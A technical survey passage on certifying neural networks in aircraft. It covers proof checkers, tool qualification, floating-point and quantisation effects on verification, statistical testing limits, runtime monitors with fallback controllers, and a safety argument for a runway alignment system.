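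PICID's certificate does not cover its first step, which simplifies the network and the property, so a mistake there could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem. PICID also supports only ReLU networks. Carcara has no formal proof of correctness. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes work on a checker that would have one, with several modes that trade reliability for speed. Isac and colleagues say the resulting checker is the only formally verified one for neural networks, but that it is restricted to small networks because it lacks support for basic optimisations.

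Only a handful of verifiers produce certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. For now, a developer may have to choose between the fastest tool and one whose answers another program can check. For a network with a few hundred units, the slower tool may be fast enough.

### Qualifying the verifier or the checker

DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe) is the aviation standard for qualifying tools whose output nobody checks. Its five levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator may need TQL-1 because it can put an error into the aircraft's software. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it normally needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is at design assurance level A or B and the developer also uses the proofs to justify dropping other verification or development activities.

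For TQL-5, the developer states what the tool must do in the project and tests that it does so in the environment where the project will run it. TQL-4 adds documented requirements for the tool itself and tests against them. Neither level requires the developer to trace every line of the tool's source code to a requirement, so DO-330 does not rule out tools written by a research group or an AI coding assistant.

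Qualifying a verifier still takes considerable work, because qualification covers only one version of the tool in one configuration. α,β-CROWN depends on a machine-learning library, graphics software and, for some benchmarks, a commercial optimisation solver, and the developer would have to reassess the tool if any of them changed. Benchmarks with known answers would help with the tests, but testing alone would not satisfy DO-333's separate requirement on soundness.

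Certificates reduce the work of tool qualification. If a qualified checker examines the certificate for every answer, the verifier does not need qualification, and the developer can replace it with a faster one at any time. The developer would still need evidence that the checker received the right network and property.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Even a checked proof usually concerns a network in exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the usual format for trained networks, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore leaves it unchanged, and

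16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, but 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1. A unit in a neural network adds many products, so its output can depend on the number format and on the order in which the software adds them.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate robustness proofs. They tested a verifier based on mixed-integer programming on two small image classifiers. They adjusted the brightness of images with robustness proofs until each proof only just succeeded, then searched the supposedly safe region for an input that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images on five standard implementations of the same arithmetic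 and found such an input in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these failures, 32 occurred in the implementation with the fastest but least accurate form of convolution.

These are extreme cases, since the search looked for proofs with almost no margin. More ordinary proofs seem to hold up well. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that calculates robustness from a limit on the network's slope. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual disturbance sizes found no certified test image that rounding made unsafe. Murray then altered the weights so that very large internal values cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search found failures for 24 of them. For two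 other altered classifiers, it found 204 and 370. An aircraft developer is unlikely to alter weights this way, but badly scaled inputs could produce large internal values by accident.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a particular machine. They built digit classifiers with a hidden part that reacts to the number format or the order of addition. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed the change in number format and the hardest of three networks that depended on the order of addition. Several of these verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this protects only their proofs about the exact network.

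The result applies most directly to software whose order of addition varies, as it often does on graphics processors. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verification to need strong assumptions about the machine, and say a deterministic machine is a great advantage. Avionics software is a better candidate for such verification than most software, because its developers already control the processor, the compiler and the compiled code. They would also have to fix the order of operations and give it to the verifier.

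### The competition's rule on near misses

Rounding also makes it hard to tell whether a counterexample is real. Suppose the requirement is that the fuel comparator's output never exceeds 1. The comparator meets this requirement, and the input (1,0) gives exactly 1. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only when a small tolerance was allowed. One tool could then have proved the requirement while another returned (1,0) as a counterexample, and both answers would have counted as correct.

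In 2026, the organisers stopped applying the tolerance to inputs, which must now meet the precondition exactly. They run each input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property (a tenth of a kilogram for the fuel comparator), the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised.

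Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds, and another machine could give a different result at the boundary. A certification project needs to be stricter and should run every near miss on the aircraft's own version of the network, since that version's output is what matters.

### Margins and outward rounding

Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculation from rounding error. When a bound falls between two numbers that the computer can store, the verifier rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up, so the range always contains the exact value. With three decimal places, 2/3 becomes 0.666 as a lower bound and 0.667 as an upper bound. Szász and colleagues prove that the range also contains the value the deployed software computes if the verifier uses the same number format and order of addition. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend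 that developers of such verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

The other approach is to prove the property with a margin for rounding error. If rounding can change the output by at most D, then proving that the output in exact arithmetic never exceeds u − D guarantees that the running network never exceeds u. The margin has to be calculated. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for a slightly larger disturbance and hoping that the difference covers the rounding.

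A standard estimate shows what D depends on. When a unit adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about

n × 0.00000006 × (sum of the products' sizes)

For a sum of 50 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the possible rounding error is 0.0003. If the products are large but cancel each other, so that their absolute values add up to 100 million, the possible error is 300. Later layers can enlarge the error, so the developer has to calculate its effect through the whole network.

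Murray's method does this for local robustness by adding D to the usual slope-based test:

gap > L·ε + D

where the gap is the difference between the top two scores, L limits how fast it can change, ε is the size of the disturbance, and D covers the rounding error at every point in the region. The test takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and rejects all the false certificates that the earlier search had exposed. It certifies slightly fewer inputs on most networks. The loss was larger for one image classifier, but measuring its errors in higher precision recovered most of it. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, though the program that applies it has no such proof.

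A more direct solution would be to verify the compiled network's source code with its actual arithmetic, but the tools for this are still weak. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its best configuration, the verifier ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC answered 371 correctly in one configuration but raised 121 false alarms.

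### Quantised networks

Avionics hardware may store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. This conversion, called quantisation, changes the network much more than floating-point rounding does. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to 256 evenly spaced values, each weight can change by up to about 0.004. In a unit with 50 inputs of size up to 1, the weighted sum can then change by up to about 0.2. A proof that the original network satisfies a property with a margin of 0.01 therefore doesn't guarantee that the quantised network satisfies it.

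The developer can verify the quantised network itself. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no total exceeds the available range, so results no longer differ between machines. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, as a possible route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantisation for the same reason. But many verifiers rely on smooth or piecewise linear functions, and rounding to integers produces steps. The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers in which most weights are either −1 or 1, the most extreme form of quantisation. No tool proved any of the 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open.

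Alternatively, the developer can keep the original proof and prove that the quantised network agrees with the original within a margin, as with a reference table. If quantisation changes the fuel comparator's output by at most 0.02, the output never exceeds 1.02, or 1,020 kilograms, well within the 1,500-kilogram limit. For advisories, if each score can move by up to d, the advice is certain to stay the same only where the best and second-best scores differ by more than 2d, so it may change close to the boundary between two advisories.

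This is the kind of evidence that EASA's objective IMP-06 calls for. The 2026 competition included 50 instances of a task called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which apparently compares networks with the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 and refuted four, with a time limit averaging about 100 seconds per instance. Comparing two versions is therefore already practical, at least for networks of that size when both use ordinary arithmetic. Rounding inside a quantised network would make the comparison harder.

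## Whether proved properties cover enough

A developer can have sound proofs about the network on board and still not know whether it is safe, because the proofs cover only some of the inputs the network will receive in flight and rule out only the errors that someone specified. Some engineers would therefore put the effort into statistical testing, which estimates how often a network fails, or into runtime protection, which limits the harm when it does.

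### How much of the input space the proofs cover

A local robustness proof for a network with five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, might allow each input to vary by 0.05 in either direction. The proof then covers a box 0.1 wide in each dimension, which fills 0.1⁵, or one hundred-thousandth, of the input space. A thousand such proofs cover at most 1% of the space, and less if the boxes overlap. If the inputs can vary by only 0.002, which is closer to real sensor noise, each box fills about a trillionth of the space.

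Proofs about whole regions cover far more inputs, but they usually constrain the output less. For example, ACAS Xu property 7 covers every input of its network but forbids only two of the five advisories. The table compares three properties of an imaginary fuel estimator for a 10,000-kilogram tank.

| Property | Share of the input space | Permitted output |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at 1,000 test points | At most 1% | Within 50 kg of the estimate at the test point |
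| Output bound | 100% | Anything from 0 to 10,000 kg |
| Agreement with a reference model | 100% | Within 50 kg of the reference |

An estimator that always reports 5,000 kilograms satisfies the first two properties. Agreement with a reference is the only property that is both broad and strict, but most functions have no reference to compare against.

Volume also doesn't reflect where the aircraft flies. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on route planners for road vehicles, describes measures of how much of the operational design domain (ODD) a set of recorded scenarios covers and how much of the recorded data fits a catalogue of scenario types. An aircraft developer could similarly calculate the share of recorded flight inputs that fall inside a proved region. A thousand boxes might fill 1% of the volume and still contain most inputs from cruising flight, but hardly any from near-collisions.

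A verifier can report coverage directly if it divides the input space as it works. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) describes VeRAPAk, a verifier that keeps a queue of unresolved regions and splits them until it has classed everything as safe or unsafe, or runs out of time. A run that stops early could still show, for example, that 92% of the space is safe, 1% unsafe and 7% unresolved. The developer also learns which regions need tests or a fallback. One counterexample is enough for VeRAPAk to class a region as unsafe, so the unsafe share may include many inputs that the network handles correctly.

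### The case for statistical testing

Statistical testing works on networks of any size, and on tasks for which nobody can write a useful formal property. MLEAP, a two-year research project for EASA, included two such tasks. One was transcribing air traffic controllers' speech in several accents, with a target word error rate of 10%. The other was finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. An engineer can measure a network's accuracy on both tasks, but cannot write "this recording contains a clearance to land" as a condition on sound samples.

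Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, rated three families of methods. Empirical methods here are field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement of the outputs.

| What to assess | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Very specific catastrophic scenarios only | Suitable | In combination with statistics |
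| States the system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large models | Needs human effort | Feasible by sampling | Feasible locally |

These ratings are judgements made in advance, not test results. They do not look biased against formal methods, since Numalis, one of the project's three organisations, sells a verifier based on abstract interpretation. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the methods so that the evidence covers as much of the input space as possible.

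They also point out that an accuracy figure means little until someone examines the errors. A detector that finds 95% of damage might miss a few examples of every kind, or it might miss all the damage from lightning strikes. Their calculated bounds on how much worse a model could perform on new data were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

### What a run of successful tests can show

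Suppose a network passes n independent tests, and each has the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that the tests leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can claim a failure probability below about one in a thousand. This claim requires the tests to be independent and the failure probability to be constant, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook.

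Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. To claim that rate, a developer needs about three billion tests, which would take about 340,000 years if each test is an hour of flight. Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. They thought developers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

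Small networks weaken the argument because they run much faster than real time. A network that answers in 20 microseconds, like those in the DLR's compressed collision avoidance system, can process three billion inputs in 17 hours, though these cover far less than three billion flight hours. If the system reads ten inputs a second and one wrong answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the failure probability per input must be below about 3 in 100 trillion. Showing that takes about 100 trillion tests, or 25 days on 1,000 processors. A large developer could run these tests, but would need a way to judge every answer. A trusted table could supply the correct answers, but a verifier could then check the network against the table without sampling.

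#### Fitting a curve to the rare failures

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a method that needs far fewer samples. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances to consider. A tool called RoMA then applies many random disturbances to an input and each time records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class. If those scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate how often they would cross a threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

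For example, if the wrong scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations away, and a normal curve puts one score in a billion beyond it. RoMA could compute this estimate from 1,000 samples. But 1,000 samples rarely extend much beyond three standard deviations, so they can't confirm that the curve is still accurate at six. If a sharp failure occupies a millionth of the region, the samples will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will then be a thousand times too low. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that the method relies on normality and may miss narrow failures.

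The best evidence for RoMA comes from the ACAS Xu networks, where its estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That accuracy is impressive for ordinary failure rates, but if the 1% is in percentage points, it is ten million times larger than a target failure rate of one in a billion.

gRoMA's margin is a bigger obstacle. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs

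n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

inputs to bring the margin down to t with confidence 1 − α. With t at one in a billion and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 billion billion. At a million inputs a second, that would take 73,000 years. The paper's example of a car's emergency braking system uses this target but contains no test results. The method therefore seems useful for moderate failure rates but not for the function it takes as its model, flight control at the strictest level. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

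#### Whether the tests resemble service

All these calculations assume that each kind of input is as common in testing as in operation. Suppose a network fails in one kind of crosswind landing, which makes up one in ten million tests but one in 10,000 landings at a particular airport. A million tests would probably include no such landing, so the developer would claim a failure probability below three in a million. At that airport, the true probability would be over 30 times that limit.

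People who prefer proofs reply that a proof requires no assumption about how often each condition occurs. It covers a crosswind landing, however rare, as long as the precondition includes that landing and the property forbids the dangerous output. This argument is strong for networks with a few physical inputs, but weaker for camera networks because the proof depends on an image model that someone has to validate statistically.

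Developers can also combine proofs with tests. Suppose proofs rule out a dangerous error in regions that contain 99.9% of operational inputs, and the target is a failure probability of one in a million. The network can then fail on up to one in a thousand of the remaining inputs and still meet the target. Showing this takes about 3,000 successful tests instead of three million. The developer must draw those tests from the unproved regions and must have good evidence for the 99.9%. Using proofs this way is better than adding more local proofs around inputs that are already easy.

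### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

The most persuasive example of a runtime monitor with a simpler fallback monitors human pilots rather than a neural network. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes over if the pilot does not respond to a warning of imminent impact. NASA credited the system with saving nine lives by about 2020. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) has published a standard for applying the same design to unmanned aircraft, and its examples include a machine-learning autopilot.

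#### What has to be proved

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) recommends that the protection be simpler than the function it watches and do no harm itself. Whatever makes the network fail must not also disable the monitor. Engineers must verify that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might take over and check that the monitor's inputs are valid.

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a proof assistant to reduce the safety of the whole arrangement to three claims:

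1. At the start, the aircraft is safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback can take over.
2. While the network is in control, the aircraft stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the aircraft is in a state that the fallback can handle.
3. From any such state, the fallback keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

The second claim must allow for the delay between checks. In one of their examples, a drone and an intruder fly towards each other along the same line, and the fallback moves the drone sideways. The network may stay in control only while the distance between them is greater than

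D + 2V · (τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the required separation, V is the top speed of each aircraft, A is the drone's sideways acceleration and τ is the longest time between checks. The square root is the time the drone needs to move D metres sideways. With D = 50 metres, V = 20 metres per second and A = 4 metres per second squared, this takes 5 seconds. Checking ten times a second gives a switching distance of 254 metres, and checking once a second gives 290.

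The proof treats the network as a black box, so the network can choose any route, even one straight at the intruder. The proof does assume that the aircraft never exceeds 20 metres per second. Proving a bound on the network's commanded speed, or adding a simple limiter, would justify that assumption if the aircraft follows the command. Such a bound is much easier to prove than good navigation.

Brat and Pai say that a function must still be assured even when runtime protection monitors it, partly because a poor network will trigger the fallback constantly.

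#### Needless interventions

A monitor has to be set for the worst case, so it often intervenes when nothing is wrong. In the drone example, the 290-metre limit is based on the two aircraft closing at 40 metres per second. If they close at 10, the drone needs only 110 metres, and the fallback starts 180 metres too early.

Monitors that flag unusual inputs can also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks ten inputs a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000. It will interrupt the network about every 2.8 hours. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the crew will see about 3,600 false alarms for each real alarm. Each interruption can add risk, for example if the fallback abandons a landing.

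Developers can reduce this drawback with better measurements and milder responses. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes monitors that estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline using satellite navigation, conventional image processing or inertial sensors, depending on which is available. The aircraft can slow down before it has to stop. Another monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, which lets the aircraft recover from a temporary intervention.

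Slagel and colleagues also prove rules for returning control to the network. For a drone that no longer meets the monitor's condition, they prove that the fallback can restore it, but not that it always will. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) treats the balance between safety, completed missions and computing time as something to measure in simulation. This seems right, because a proof of safety does not show how often the fallback will interrupt a flight.

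Some functions have no obvious fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one that has just touched down at high speed still has to steer. If the camera network is its only source of guidance, a monitor has no independent estimate to compare with the network's. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) therefore combines monitoring with statistical analysis before flight to support EASA's assurance objectives.

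### Overarching properties and the runway alignment case

A certification authority has to decide whether all this evidence adds up. In 2016, the FAA began looking for a minimum set of properties that would be enough to certify a product. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the resulting three overarching properties:

- Intent: the defined functions correctly and completely capture the behaviour that people want.
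- Correctness: the implementation performs those functions correctly under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A verifier can't check any of these directly because they concern a whole product and its purpose. According to the white paper, they are too abstract to serve as a means of compliance without further detail. A developer has to break each one into claims and support every claim with evidence.

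In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE tried this on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. They assumed design assurance level A because a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy.

The system has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each feeds its own network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the training data. The flight management system then combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

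#### Where a proved property would fit

Verified properties are used mainly in the correctness argument. Paul and colleagues use requirements to connect a network's robustness, accuracy and stability to the hazards of the whole system. One such requirement would be a limit on the heading error, derived from the hazard of leaving the runway as in the taxiway calculation. A proof that the network stays within that limit would be evidence for correctness.

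The example requirements are not yet precise enough for formal proof. The main one is that the network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline when it receives a filtered image. It includes no permitted error and doesn't cover sideways position. A second requirement, for robustness, is that the training data must include all known non-adversarial variations in the input. A reviewer can inspect the data for these, but good data do not guarantee a robust network. Paul and colleagues leave the quality of this second requirement outside their scope and prescribe no tool for producing evidence. They provide a structure for an argument, but the proofs still have to be supplied.

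Trying to prove a property can also help check intent, meaning whether the requirements match what the engineers want. The ACAS Xu engineers found through a counterexample that one of their requirements was stricter than they wanted, and an argument for intent should expose such mistakes.

#### Innocuity and the three networks

Innocuity is the hardest of the three because nobody can identify the parts of a network that are not needed to meet its requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard and require a remedy for each, either in the network's own requirements or in equipment that receives its output. The argument depends on the list being complete, which they concede is hard to prove.

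One item on the list is a wrong answer to a normal image that the network has never seen. To address this, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Read literally, this requirement misses a case in which two networks agree on the same wrong position. An announcement also does little good in the version of the system without a human supervisor, unless another function can take over the steering.

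Redundancy helps only if the networks fail on different images. If each of the three fails on one night image in 1,000, all three fail together once in a billion images if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if they fail on the same images. Butler and Finelli warned that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. There is some reason to worry that the networks in the example would fail together, because darkness affects all three cameras and the example network's mean squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. The public images behind the example come only from a simulated camera on the right wing, so the other two networks would need their own data.

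The input filters can fail together too. If fog makes all three reject their images, the aircraft loses its steering information, which the hazard assessment also classes as catastrophic.

### Unintended behaviour, rare conditions and inputs outside the ODD

The table compares the evidence against three problems that a safety argument has to address.

| Evidence | Unintended behaviour | Rare conditions | Inputs outside the ODD |
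|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness proofs | Expose abrupt changes near test points | Help only if a test point lies nearby | Not covered, unless engineers choose points there |
| Region-wide proofs | Rule out the stated errors throughout a region | Cover every case in the region, however rare | Covered if the precondition extends that far |
| Statistical tests | Can reveal errors nobody anticipated | Weak for failures rarer than about 3 in n | Not covered |
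| Monitor and fallback | Limits the effects without finding the cause | Works if the monitor can detect the danger in time | Works if the monitor and fallback still function there |

According to Ladner and colleagues, Collins Aerospace proposed its bearing-wear benchmark partly because assessing correctness and robustness is a crucial step towards showing the absence of unintended functions. Proofs can rule out only errors that someone can describe. Realistic tests have an advantage here, because an engineer may notice a strange manoeuvre in simulation that they had never thought to forbid. The engineer can then write a property that forbids it and use a verifier to check whether it can happen elsewhere.

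Proofs that cover a whole region of inputs are the strongest evidence of how a network behaves in rare conditions. A monitor can also protect against these conditions, but only if engineers have verified that the fallback works in them.

Inputs outside the ODD are a problem for every approach, but less of a problem for networks with a few physical inputs. For these networks, an engineer can often extend the precondition to every value the sensors can report and prove at least an output bound there. For a camera, that set contains every possible image, so the developer has to rely on a filter for abnormal images. Paul and colleagues list how to define "abnormal" among the open questions.
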